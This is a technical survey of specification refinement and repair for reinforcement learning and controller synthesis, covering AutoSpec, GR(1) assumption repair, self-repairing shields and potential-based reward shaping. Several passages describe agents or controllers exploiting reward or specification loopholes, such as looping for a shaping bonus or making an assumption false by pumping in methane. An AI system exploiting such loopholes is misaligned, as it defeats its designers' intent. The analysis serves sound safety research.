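The same procedure can discard places the designer does want, as with the half-trained office robot that had reached only desk 1. The wording of the task affects whether this happens. "Achieve (d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ d₃)" creates one vertex for all three desks, and shrinking it can remove two of them. "Achieve d₁ or achieve d₂ or achieve d₃" permits the same runs but creates three vertices, and shrinking one doesn't affect the others. Desk 3 then stays in the specification, although DiRL still returns a policy for a single path, so the robot may never go there.

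The test world for the other half of SeqRefine had a narrow, dangerous passage just below the goal. The shortest route went through it, and the agent often failed there. AutoSpec collected the last ten states of each failed run and banned the area around them. The agent learned to take a wider but longer route, and its success rate rose from 30% to 75%.

A designer may welcome that trade, but the original specification allowed the passage, and a better policy might have crossed it safely. The ban remains even if the policy improves. It can also cover places where no run failed, because a convex shape includes everything between its points. If runs fail at both ends of a straight corridor, the whole corridor becomes forbidden.

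### Adding a waypoint

AddRefine splits edges that are too long to learn in one piece. It takes the state at the middle step of each successful run and draws a convex hull around these states. The part of the hull inside the safe area becomes a waypoint region. AddRefine then replaces the old edge with one from the source to the waypoint and another from the waypoint to the goal, both with the old edge's safe area. A run that completes both edges has travelled from the source to the goal without leaving that area, which is all the old edge required. In a test with a long route through several rooms, this raised the success rate from 20% to 90%.

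However, a run that skips the waypoint no longer counts, even if it is faster and safer than any run in the sample. Suppose the direct route to a goal takes 20 steps, but the few successes of a half-trained agent wander for 60 steps through a back corridor. Their midpoints lie in the corridor, so the new specification requires every future run to pass through it. If the designer wanted short routes but never wrote that down, because any sensible agent would take one, the new specification rules out the direct route they wanted.

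The designer could still use the waypoint only for training and judge the finished policy by the old formula. This check would correctly show that the policy does the original task, but it would not reveal the detour, because the old formula also accepts long routes.

### Splitting the region where an edge begins

Sometimes an agent succeeds from one part of a region and fails from another. PastRefine sorts the sampled runs by outcome and looks for a hyperplane (a straight line in two dimensions) that separates the successful starting states from the others. The successful side becomes a new vertex, and the failing edge now starts there. This makes the previous subtask stricter, because the agent has to arrive in the successful part of the region.

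Soundness again follows because the new region lies inside the old one. Taken literally, the pseudocode keeps only the sampled starting points on the successful side, and an agent in a continuous space would almost never land exactly on one of them. The proof instead assumes that the new region includes everything in the old region on that side of the line, which is evidently what Ambadkar and colleagues intended.

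Their test used a task with an intermediate region and a goal, where the agent could not reach the goal from some of the intermediate states. The success rate rose from 40% to 80%. Such a rise can mislead, because dropping the bad starting states raises an edge's success rate even if the policy does not change. The right measure is the product of the edges' success rates along the whole path, which includes the added difficulty of reaching a good starting state. According to the paper, its plots show that product.

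Splitting a region is more dangerous when whole runs begin there. Suppose a hospital robot has to work from every ward but keeps failing from two of them. A split could remove those two wards from the task, which would raise the success rate over the rest. The theorem would still hold, because a run from an excluded ward doesn't satisfy the refined specification and so cannot violate the implication. The definition of the graph rules out such a split by requiring the starting vertex to cover every state in which a run can begin. But the pseudocode has no step that skips edges leaving this vertex, so whoever implements AutoSpec has to add one. The main text describes the test as a split of the "starting region", though the appendix shows that AutoSpec split the intermediate one.

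Ambadkar and colleagues also tested changes to regions on a simulated robot arm that had to pass through a red region and then a green one, with a wall in the way that it could not sense. AutoSpec first removed the part of the red region that the arm could not reach, then the part from which it could not get to the green region. A designer would have had trouble drawing the right regions by hand.

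### Adding a route

OrRefine looks least like a strengthening, because it adds edges. Suppose the edge from u to u′ fails, and another vertex v also has an edge to u′. OrRefine adds an edge from u to v, so the agent can reach u′ through v. The new edge has the same safe area as the failing one, and on the edge from v to u′ the agent must now stay within both that edge's original safe area and the failing edge's. In the test, the direct path from one intermediate region to the goal was blocked and had a success rate of zero. Adding an edge to a second intermediate region gave the agent a route that worked.

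The detour permits nothing new, because both of its legs stay inside the safe area of the old edge, so a run from u through v to u′ has already completed the task on that edge. It also removes some permission, because runs that arrive at v from elsewhere now have to obey an additional safety condition on their way to u′. Ambadkar and colleagues instead argue that the change is sound because the detour uses only existing vertices and respects the original safety conditions. That does not quite establish soundness, since a path through permitted places can still visit them in a forbidden order.

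However, the argument covers only runs that go from v to u′. If v has another exit, a run can use the new edge to get to v and then leave by that exit, and the old specification may forbid this. Consider the task

((achieve A or achieve B) ensuring dry); (achieve C or (achieve D ensuring dry)); achieve dock.

Suppose a robot must reach station A or B without crossing a wet floor. It must then either reach C by any route or reach D without crossing a wet floor, and finally return to its dock. If the edge from A to C fails, OrRefine adds an edge from A to B, because B also has an edge to C. The new edge allows wet floors because the edge from A to C did. A run can now reach A on dry ground, cross the wet floor to B, continue on dry ground to D, and dock. The new graph accepts this run, but the old specification rejects it because a robot that never visits C must stay dry all the way to D.

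So the theorem fails for OrRefine as written. This is easy to fix: OrRefine could add a copy of B whose only exit leads to C, so that every added run would satisfy the old edge. The gap probably did not affect the experiments, because in the original graphs for those tasks each vertex that could serve as a detour has only one exit. But the case shows that even a short proof about a small language is worth checking again, particularly for a rewrite that adds something.

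### A hundred rooms

Ambadkar and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds and estimated each edge's success rate from 1,000 runs. A thousand runs give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the rates for individual policies are reliable. Five seeds give a less reliable estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

The largest experiment combined the four rewrites in a world of 100 rooms. The agent had to pass through one of two regions, then a third region, then one of two more, and finally reach the goal. The success rate was near zero with DiRL alone and about 60% with AutoSpec. AutoSpec shrank one goal region, split another region, and found a way around where a direct path failed.

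These figures do not fit the acceptance rule. In all experiments p was 0.99, but the rewritten tasks with a single procedure reached only 75% to 90%. According to the pseudocode, AutoSpec should have rejected those rewrites. If all four edges of a path in the large world had passed at 0.99, their combined success rate would have been about 96%. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that they chose a very demanding threshold so that successive improvements would show in the plots, which suggests that the software kept rewrites that improved an edge without reaching p. They do not state what rule it used. This matters to a designer because the threshold is the only check on whether a restriction is worth having. Under a looser rule, AutoSpec could forbid part of a task for a modest gain.

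In a further test, the software generated a new world for each of five seeds, placing the regions at random in a ten-by-ten grid and giving each pair of adjacent rooms a door with probability 0.5. DiRL alone stayed at about 20%. AutoSpec reached about 60% according to the main text, but about 50% according to the appendix. For the hardest edges, the main text reports that rewriting raised the figure from below 20% to above 90%, while the appendix reports a rise from 10–15% to 50–70%. The lower figures are safer to rely on because they come with the more detailed account, which identifies the edge that caused most of the trouble in four of the five worlds. Both sets of figures show a large improvement over DiRL alone.

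AutoSpec also had more training. Its runs in the 100-room world averaged about 390 seconds, compared with 240 for DiRL, because it trained four to seven additional edges. Giving DiRL the extra time on the original specification, as a control, would have separated the effect of the rewriting from that of the training. DiRL's rate hardly changed between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, so extra time alone would probably not have closed the gap.

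AutoSpec did not help a different learner, LSTS, on the 100-room task. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes LSTS, which is designed to minimise the total number of interactions with the environment. It spreads its effort over many edges at once, whereas DiRL works outwards from the start. LSTS never completed the edges into the last two intermediate regions or the goal. Goal shrinking, waypoints and source splitting all need successful runs, and there were none. OrRefine does not need them, but it does need an alternative vertex that the agent can reach, and this part of the graph had none. AutoSpec therefore reported that it could not refine the specification. This kind of help is much less available to an agent that never succeeds than to one that sometimes does.

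### Why the search can fail

AutoSpec is not complete, meaning that it can miss a working refinement when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no sound method can be complete. They rely on a known result that no algorithm can always decide whether a given policy reaches a region with probability at least p, either in general continuous environments or for programs that combine random choices with arbitrary computation. A refinement method would have to decide this to know whether a candidate works.

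The argument confuses how often a policy succeeds, which is undecidable, with whether one specification implies another, which is the theorem's definition of soundness. AutoSpec mostly ensures this implication by building new regions inside old ones. If soundness means only this implication, and a working refinement is one that some policy can satisfy with probability p, then the trivial method of returning the old specification unchanged is both sound and complete. The old specification implies itself, and any policy that satisfies a refinement with probability p satisfies the old specification with at least that probability.

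AutoSpec searches for a refinement that a particular learner can master with a fixed amount of training. It estimates the resulting success rate from sampled runs without certifying it, which is good enough for most purposes and is not ruled out by the undecidability result. The search is limited in practice because AutoSpec has four kinds of rewrite, computes most of them from the runs of a failing policy, and tries one version of each. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a refinement that exists, especially when success is very rare, and that the regions it finds need not be the tightest possible. The proofs also assume that the software correctly detects which region the agent is in.

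Strengthening a specification never raises any policy's success rate, so if no policy can satisfy the original with probability p, none can satisfy a strengthened version with probability p. If only one room in a goal region is blocked, the agent can still go to another. If the whole region is behind a wall, every sound refinement also fails, and the task becomes possible only if the new specification permits something the old one did not.

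## What must be given up when a specification cannot be met?

AutoSpec is designed only to tighten a task, so it cannot help when no policy can perform the original. The same limit applies when a controller must succeed whatever its environment does, because if no controller can meet the original specification, none can meet a stronger version of it.

A rewrite can make a specification that cannot be met achievable by weakening the requirements on the system or by adding assumptions about the world. If an added assumption is false, the system no longer has to meet the requirements.

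### A game against the environment

Specifications for such controllers usually take the form A → G, where A is a set of assumptions about the environment and G is a set of guarantees the system must meet if those assumptions hold. A standard example is a mine pump, which must remove water before the mine floods but could cause an explosion if it runs near methane. Sensors detect high water and methane, and the controller only turns the pump on or off. Georgescu and colleagues specify the task with four formulas, in which ○ means "at the next step" and Y means "at the previous step".

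| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | □(highwater → ○pump) | the pump is on one step after high water |
| Guarantee 2 | □(methane → ○¬pump) | the pump is off one step after methane |
| Assumption 1 | □((Y pump ∧ pump) → ○¬highwater) | two steps of pumping clear the high water |
| Assumption 2 | □¬(highwater ∧ methane) | high water and methane never coincide |

These formulas belong to a fragment of temporal logic, GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1). Each half of a GR(1) specification may contain only conditions on the first state, rules that link one step to the next, and requirements that something happen infinitely often (□◇p). These limits allow software to decide in polynomial time whether a suitable controller exists and, if one does, to build it. For unrestricted temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

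The software treats the specification as a game. At each step the environment picks the sensor readings, and then the controller picks the pump setting. The specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every sequence of readings the assumptions allow. If it is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy.

The mine pump specification is realizable because the controller can switch the pump on after high water and off after methane. Without Assumption 2, however, the environment can force a violation in one move by raising both readings, since the pump must then be both on and off at the next step. Some runs still satisfy the specification, such as one in which neither hazard ever appears, but the controller cannot guarantee such a run.

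### Assuming more about the world

One repair leaves the guarantees alone and adds an assumption that forbids the counterstrategy. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate this. In their example, the environment controls a "request" signal and a "clear" signal, and the system issues grants, which it can mark as valid. The system has to meet four guarantees:

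- Every request eventually leads to a grant.
- No grant comes one step after a grant or a clear.
- Nothing is valid while "clear" is on.
- A valid grant occurs infinitely often.

The environment wins by leaving both its signals on forever, since no grant can then be valid.

Their software finds general patterns that hold in every run of the counterstrategy, fills them with variables the user chose, and negates the results to get candidate assumptions. One candidate is that "request" is off infinitely often. This defeats the original counterstrategy, but the environment can still win by keeping only "clear" on. The software then adds another assumption and tries again, up to a depth the user sets. The assumption needed can be stronger than it first appears. Requiring "clear" to be off infinitely often is not enough, because the environment can switch it off for one step at a time, and a valid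 grant needs two consecutive steps without it.

Adding the assumption "false" makes every specification trivially realizable, because A → G is then always true. Alur and colleagues discard candidate assumptions that contradict the existing ones and leave the user to check that the rest fit the design intent.

Adding an assumption weakens a specification even though no guarantee changes, because the controller does not have to meet the guarantees once an assumption fails. A mine pump controller built on Assumption 2 may do anything after high water and methane coincide, including running the pump while methane is present. Adding an assumption is still attractive because the guarantees stay the same, so a designer who reads only the guarantees will see nothing missing. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that designers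 may adopt assumptions because the assumptions make a controller possible, whether or not they describe the real environment.

Researchers have tried to limit this loss by assuming as little as possible. A weaker assumption fails in fewer situations, so the guarantees apply in more of them. Alur and colleagues compute the weakest assumption for each pattern and choice of variables. Davide Cavezza and colleagues later searched step by step for minimal additions, and Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel draw on that work.

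Some assumptions can also fail without anyone being able to tell. A monitor can detect that Assumption 2 is false as soon as high water and methane coincide. Georgescu and colleagues also consider a version of the mine pump in which high water must always clear eventually. This version is unrealizable if methane can persist forever, so they assume that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite record can refute this assumption, because two steps without methane may still occur later. Their monitor can only issue a warning after a long wait.

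### Searching near the old specification

A missing assumption is not always the problem, since an existing assumption or guarantee may be wrong. AuRUS, a program that Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023) present in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, can change both halves of a specification. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate specifications, mutates and recombines their formulas, and retains the candidates with the highest scores. The score of a candidate S′ for an original S is

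f(S′) = α·status(S′) + β·syn(S, S′) + γ·sem(S, S′).

The status term is 1 if the candidate is realizable and consistent, 0.5 if it is consistent but unrealizable, and lower if it contains a contradiction. The syntactic term averages two fractions: the share of the old specification's subformulas that survive, and the share of the new one's subformulas that were already in the old. The semantic term does the same for behaviours:

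sem(S, S′) = ½ · (#(S ∧ S′) / #S + #(S ∧ S′) / #S′),

where # is the number of runs, up to a fixed length, that satisfy a formula.

Computer scientists call this problem model counting. Exact counts took about 6,000 seconds for a set of 50 formulas and runs of ten steps. Brizzio and colleagues estimate the counts by translating each formula into an automaton and counting paths through it with matrix multiplication, which took two seconds. The estimates can be far off, and in one example the method counts 108 runs when there are 351. But the score is mainly for ranking candidates, and in nine of ten sets of formulas the estimates gave exactly the same order as the true counts.

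In each of ten runs, AuRUS found repairs for all 26 unrealizable specifications tested. It produced on average 481 repairs for one version of the mine pump specification, but only three for each of the two hardest specifications.

When there are hundreds of possible repairs, someone has to choose among them. Brizzio and colleagues illustrate this with an arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. Each of two processes must eventually get access after it asks, but neither may have access while the resource is inactive. The environment can make this impossible by keeping the resource inactive forever. One repair assumes that the resource is active infinitely often. Another replaces the rule about inactivity with a rule that the two processes never have access at the same time, so the arbiter may now grant access to an inactive resource. Both repairs make the specification realizable,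 and Brizzio and colleagues say a domain expert has to decide which is acceptable.

### Repairing a shield after a surprise

SpecRepair starts from a specification that was realizable until the environment did something the assumptions excluded. Georgescu and colleagues use it to maintain a shield, a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment. The shield blocks any action that would break a rule or lead to a state from which the guarantees can no longer be met, and substitutes a permitted one. Otherwise the agent is free to pursue its reward. In the mine pump, a shield built on Assumption 2 has no permitted action when high water and methane occur together.

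The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor detects that the environment has violated an assumption and records the run so far, τ.
2. A learning program weakens the violated assumptions until τ satisfies them. In the mine pump, it can simply delete Assumption 2.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the old guarantees are realizable under the new assumptions. If they are, it builds a new shield and the repair is finished.
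4. If they are not, the synthesis program produces a counterstrategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that this counterstrategy no longer causes a violation. This repeats until the specification is realizable.

The soundness theorem has four parts. For new assumptions A′ and new guarantees G′,

(i) τ ⊨ A′;

(ii) A′ → G′ is realizable;

(iii) for every infinite run σ, σ ⊨ A ⇒ σ ⊨ A′;

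(iv) for every infinite run σ, σ ⊨ G ⇒ σ ⊨ G′.

Part (iv) runs in the opposite direction to AutoSpec's theorem, so a system that meets G′ can violate G, and the repair is meant to allow this. The four parts set no limit on how much the guarantees can be weakened. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel point out that all four hold if both A′ and G′ are "true". SpecRepair avoids this outcome in practice by trying smaller weakenings first.

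### Flood or explosion

Without Assumption 2, the mine pump's two guarantees conflict only when high water and methane occur together. This conflict has two natural repairs.

| | Methane-first repair | Water-first repair |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | □((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → ○pump) | unchanged |
| Guarantee 2 | unchanged | □((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → ○¬pump) |
| Pump after both hazards | off | on |
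| Danger | flood | explosion |

Both repairs satisfy the whole theorem. They delete the same assumption, so the new assumptions accept the observed run and everything the old ones accepted, as parts (i) and (iii) require. Each repair also adds a condition to one guarantee, so that guarantee applies in fewer cases. Any run that met the old guarantees therefore meets the new ones, as part (iv) requires. Both repairs are realizable because the two guarantees never require opposite actions at the same step.

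AuRUS's similarity measures do not distinguish the two repairs either, at least when applied only to the guarantees. For any one step, there are eight combinations of high water, methane and the next pump setting. The old guarantees allow four, and each repair allows those four plus one more, so each repair has a semantic similarity of ½ · (4/4 + 4/5) = 0.9. The semantic scores stay equal over longer runs, and the syntactic scores are also equal, because swapping high water with methane and "on" with "off" turns one repair into the other. Including Assumption 1 could break the tie, since it concerns only water, but the difference in scores would not reflect whether a flood is worse than an explosion.

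Over long runs, careful and crude repairs also get nearly the same semantic score. Brizzio and colleagues use runs of 20 steps. At that length, with the guarantees alone, the second fraction shrinks to (4/5)²⁰, or about 0.01, and each repair scores 0.51. Deleting one guarantee scores 0.50.

Georgescu and colleagues adopt the methane-first repair because they judge pumping in methane to be highly dangerous. Most designers would probably agree, but their agreement would rest on knowledge of mines, since nothing in the formulas supports that judgement. Someone might choose differently if miners were trapped below rising water.

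They then tested the method in a simulated mine. Agents trained for 200,000 steps in which the two hazards never coincided, and were then tested in conditions where they could. The reward penalised high water, electricity costs and switching the pump. A run counted as a success if it satisfied both guarantees of the methane-first repair. The figures for the learning agents are averages over ten training runs.

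| Controller | Successful test runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with the old shield, unrestricted when the guarantees conflict | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with the self-repairing shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |

With the self-repairing shield, the agent earned only slightly less reward than with the old shield. It also did much better than the fixed controller, which satisfied the same guarantees but ignored electricity prices. This is good evidence that a shield can adapt during use without making the agent useless.

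The 100% success rate should be interpreted carefully, because the repair also set the criterion for success. No controller can satisfy the original guarantees in a run where the hazards coincide and another step follows. Judged by the water-first repair, the self-repairing agent would have failed every such run, because it never pumps after methane. Such runs were probably common, since the old shield enforced both guarantees except when they conflicted. Its agent could therefore fail only after the hazards coincided, and none of its test runs succeeded.

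The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The specification required the submarine never to run out of oxygen and to keep rescuing divers at four depths. The submarine used one unit of oxygen per step underwater in training, but in the test it began using two per step when 48 of its 64 units were left. The repair dropped the assumption that consumption would not speed up at that point, and deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest depths. This is plausible because a full tank lasts 32 steps at the faster rate, while return trips to those depths take 34 and 46.

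Across five training runs, agents with the old shield always failed the oxygen test, and agents with the self-repairing shield always passed it. The agents with the self-repairing shield had an average game score of 59 (standard error 20), compared with 76 (standard error 14) for agents whose shield used the repaired specification from the start, so the difference may be due to chance. Two standard methods for safe reinforcement learning also passed every time, but they scored only about 20.

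Success in Seaquest meant only that the oxygen never ran out. Georgescu and colleagues left out rescues because a shield can keep a rescue possible but cannot make the agent carry it out. An agent could therefore have a perfect success rate without rescuing anybody, even at the two depths where the rescue goal remains. The repair is at least easy to inspect, because the software prints the violated assumption and the deleted goals.

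### Preferring one repair to another

Some repairs give up more than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel return to the arbiter, in a version that assumes the resource is always active and also guarantees that the two processes never have access at the same time. Titus Buckworth and colleagues had applied the 2023 procedure behind SpecRepair to this specification after a run in which the resource became inactive. The procedure deleted the assumption, and then the guarantee that neither process gets access while the resource is inactive. The repaired arbiter could therefore ignore the activity signal.

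No guarantee had to be given up. All four are realizable if the assumption is weakened to "the resource is active infinitely often", because the arbiter can then wait until the resource is active again. The older procedure could not weaken "always" to "infinitely often". It also stopped at the first assumption repair it found, although another repair it could have made would also have kept every guarantee. Its result was therefore due more to the limits of its search than to a real conflict in the task.

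To compare repairs, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel propose a set of axioms, which amount to the following rules:

- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, prefer the one with stronger guarantees.
- If they have equivalent guarantees, prefer the one with stronger assumptions.
- If one repair has both stronger assumptions and stronger guarantees, prefer it.
- If neither set of guarantees implies the other, prefer neither repair.

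No repair in the comparison has stronger assumptions or guarantees than the original specification, so "stronger" always means closer to the original. Preferring stronger guarantees is a sensible default. The preference for stronger assumptions is more controversial and is the opposite of the usual preference for weak ones.

They argue that one surprise reveals little about the environment. If the assumption "a always holds" fails, it could be weakened to "a or b always holds" or to "a holds infinitely often". In an example they constructed, either change preserves all the guarantees. But if the software picks one and a later surprise violates it, the next version may have to be weak enough to cover both. The strongest such assumption that GR(1) can express is "a or b holds infinitely often", and the guarantees are no longer realizable under it. A more cautious first repair might have avoided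 this loss.

The axioms were tested on five specifications: the arbiter, the mine pump, a lift and two sets of traffic lights. The new method, which weakens formulas, was compared with a simpler one that deletes them. For the mine pump, the new method generated 3,762 realizable candidates, of which 1,218 were logically distinct and 17 were preferred. It then merged the 17 into one repair. In all five cases, the new method's final repair was preferable to every repair by deletion.

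That result shows that the search works, but it is weak evidence for the axioms, because the axioms were used to judge which repair was better. This measure also gives the new method a large advantage, because a weakened formula is at least as strong as no formula. No designer judged whether the preferred repairs were closer to what they wanted.

The lift example shows that the axioms can rank the worse repair higher. The original specification assumes that passengers never have all three call buttons on at once, and the observed run violates this while the lift is at floor 1. Deleting the assumption leaves every guarantee realizable, so the lift can still answer every call whatever passengers press. Yet the axioms rank this repair below one that allows three simultaneous calls only when the lift is at floor 1 and one other signal is off, as in the observed run. Under the second repair, if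 all three buttons are on while the lift is at floor 2, an assumption fails and the controller no longer has to answer any calls. The second repair is closer to the original text but guarantees passengers less. Keeping the weakened assumption could prevent a loss if another assumption fails later, but only if passengers happen to obey it.

The axioms also cannot take into account what the variables mean. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show this by writing the mine pump's guarantees with the letters a, b and c. In that form, the two repairs by deletion are equally good. The reason to keep the methane ban is clear only to someone who knows that b stands for methane and c for the pump. People therefore have to make such choices, and Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel suggest that future versions let stakeholders set priorities.

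For the mine pump, however, they report that no choice was needed, which the repaired formulas in their appendix do not support. Their comparison lists the guarantees of the preferred repair as equivalent to the originals, and they describe the result as "bypassing the necessity of stakeholder involvement". In the repaired formulas, Guarantee 1 is unchanged, but the methane ban now allows the pump to be on one step after methane if high water and methane are both present at that next step. The repair also adds the assumption that high water and methane never occur together while the pump is on. The exception cannot arise when this assumption holds, which may be why the comparison treats the guarantees as equivalent.

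Suppose both hazards appear while the pump is off, as in the run that prompted the repair. The new assumption still holds. If both hazards then disappear, the controller loses, because Guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on, since the water was high one step earlier, and the methane ban requires it to be off. But if the controller switches the pump on at the moment both hazards appear, the assumption becomes false, and from then on the controller no longer has to meet the guarantees. The specification is realizable only because the controller can make the assumption false by running the pump in methane.

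Simply restricting new assumptions to variables that the environment controls would exclude this kind of repair. AuRUS applies this restriction when it creates its first candidates because, as Brizzio and colleagues explain, a system could otherwise satisfy the specification by breaking the assumption itself. The preference axioms contain no such restriction, and they rank the assumption about the pump higher because it is strong.

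## Can a reward be changed without changing the best behaviour?

If a task is achievable but its reward is too sparse to learn from, the designer can add a bonus for progress without giving anything up, although a careless bonus changes the task. In a 1998 experiment quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of bonus, potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best.

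### A bonus that cancels itself

Suppose an agent starts at A and moves to B. From B it can go back to A or reach a goal worth 4, which ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering B.

| Reward | Loop between A and B forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| With 1 added for entering B | 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
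| With a potential-based bonus | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 + … = 0 | 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6 |

The plain bonus makes looping the best policy. For the potential-based version, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ(B) is 1 and the other potentials are 0. Entering B therefore adds 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 1 wherever the agent goes next. After discounting, the penalty for leaving cancels the bonus for entering, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

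The same cancellation happens in every environment. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and both terms have the same discount. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. For every policy π, then,

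J_R+F(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting state. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies as well as the optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.2 short of the best return under the new reward also falls exactly 0.2 short under the old one.

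The discount factor in the bonus has to match the learner's. Suppose a programmer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(B) set to 10. Looping is then worth 10 − 9 + 8.1 − …, or 5.26, and finishing is worth 10 + 0.9 × (4 − 10) = 4.6. These are the same returns as with the plain bonus, so the agent should again prefer looping.

### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a fixed bonus does not equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there is an environment and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. In outline, such a bonus must add up to different totals along two routes with the same start, end and length. In an environment where the agent's only choice is between those routes, and the original reward slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus, adding the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

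The converse applies to a bonus fixed before the environment is chosen. In any particular environment, many other bonuses are harmless. A bonus of 0.5 for entering B makes looping worth 2.63 and finishing worth 4.1, so the agent should still finish. If the goal were worth only 2, the same bonus would make looping better, because finishing would be worth 2.3. Doubling the reward also preserves the ranking of policies. This does not contradict the converse, because the amount added depends on the original reward.

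*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. To use changes beyond the potential-based form, a designer would need to know a good deal about which policies are optimal, and finding a good policy is usually the reason for training. Potential-based changes require no such knowledge. A tool can ask a language model only for Φ and compute the bonus F from it, so the bonus will be potential-based however poor the model's suggestion is. There is no such guarantee if the model writes the whole bonus, and Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*.

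### Where the run stops

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears only if runs go on forever. Most training software ends a run when the agent reaches a goal or a time limit, and then part of the bonus remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, moving to the first yields 100 + 10γ and moving to the second yields 1,000γ. For any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent should choose the second state, even though it has no reward of its own.

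This could not happen in an endless run. An agent that stayed in the second state would receive γΦ − Φ at every later step, and the discounted sum of those amounts is −Φ, which cancels its gain on arrival. If the software stops the run on arrival, the agent never receives those amounts and keeps the gain. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if a time limit stopped it. The same state keeps its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

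The remedy is particularly important for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training them set γ to 1. With that setting, the final potential stays at full size even after a very long response.

### Potentials that change during training

Ng and colleagues assumed a fixed potential, but software that learns a potential keeps revising it. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, provided the software uses the same value when the agent leaves a state as it used when the agent arrived. The two terms then still cancel, however the potential changes afterwards. If the software uses a model to score the state again before the agent leaves, and the new score is different, the difference stays in the total.

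They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one condition, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The potentials never stopped changing in either condition, but in 100 repetitions of each, the agents learned the 41-step route. They took longer than agents without shaping.

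*Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned model of response length as a potential for training language models, but warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes with the policy. This is consistent with Devlin and Kudenko's result, which adds a bookkeeping condition that the standard theorem does not need. A potential would not help a designer who wants shorter answers, because it would leave the preference between long and short answers unchanged.

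### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions, such as "turn right here", rather than states. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) allows the potential to depend on both, so the bonus becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Many agents keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action. The bonus makes each Q-value too low by Φ(s, a), so the method works only if the agent adds that amount back before comparing actions.

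In the small example, the best return from B is 4 if the agent goes to the goal and 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 if it turns back first. Suppose an adviser recommends going to the goal by giving that action a potential of 5. The action's shaped value drops to 4 − 5 = −1, while the value of turning back stays at 3.24. If the agent compares these values without correcting for the potential, the advice will make it turn back instead of going to the goal.

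In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a later method meant to make the correction unnecessary, in which the agent learns an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice during training. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is false and that the optimal policy can change. This happens because the method's update rule adjusts the potential Φ until γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the expert's reward, so once the potential has settled, the agent receives the raw advice as a bonus.

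The original experiments could not reveal the error because they used good advice, which speeds up learning whether or not the guarantee holds. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restores the guarantee, but good advice no longer helped once the correction was applied. They instead recommend biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training and gradually reducing that bias to zero.

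### Letting a model supply the potential

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. They use a multiple of that score as the potential. They conclude that the optimal policies stay the same no matter how wrong the scores are. The idea is sound, but their algorithm does not quite implement it.

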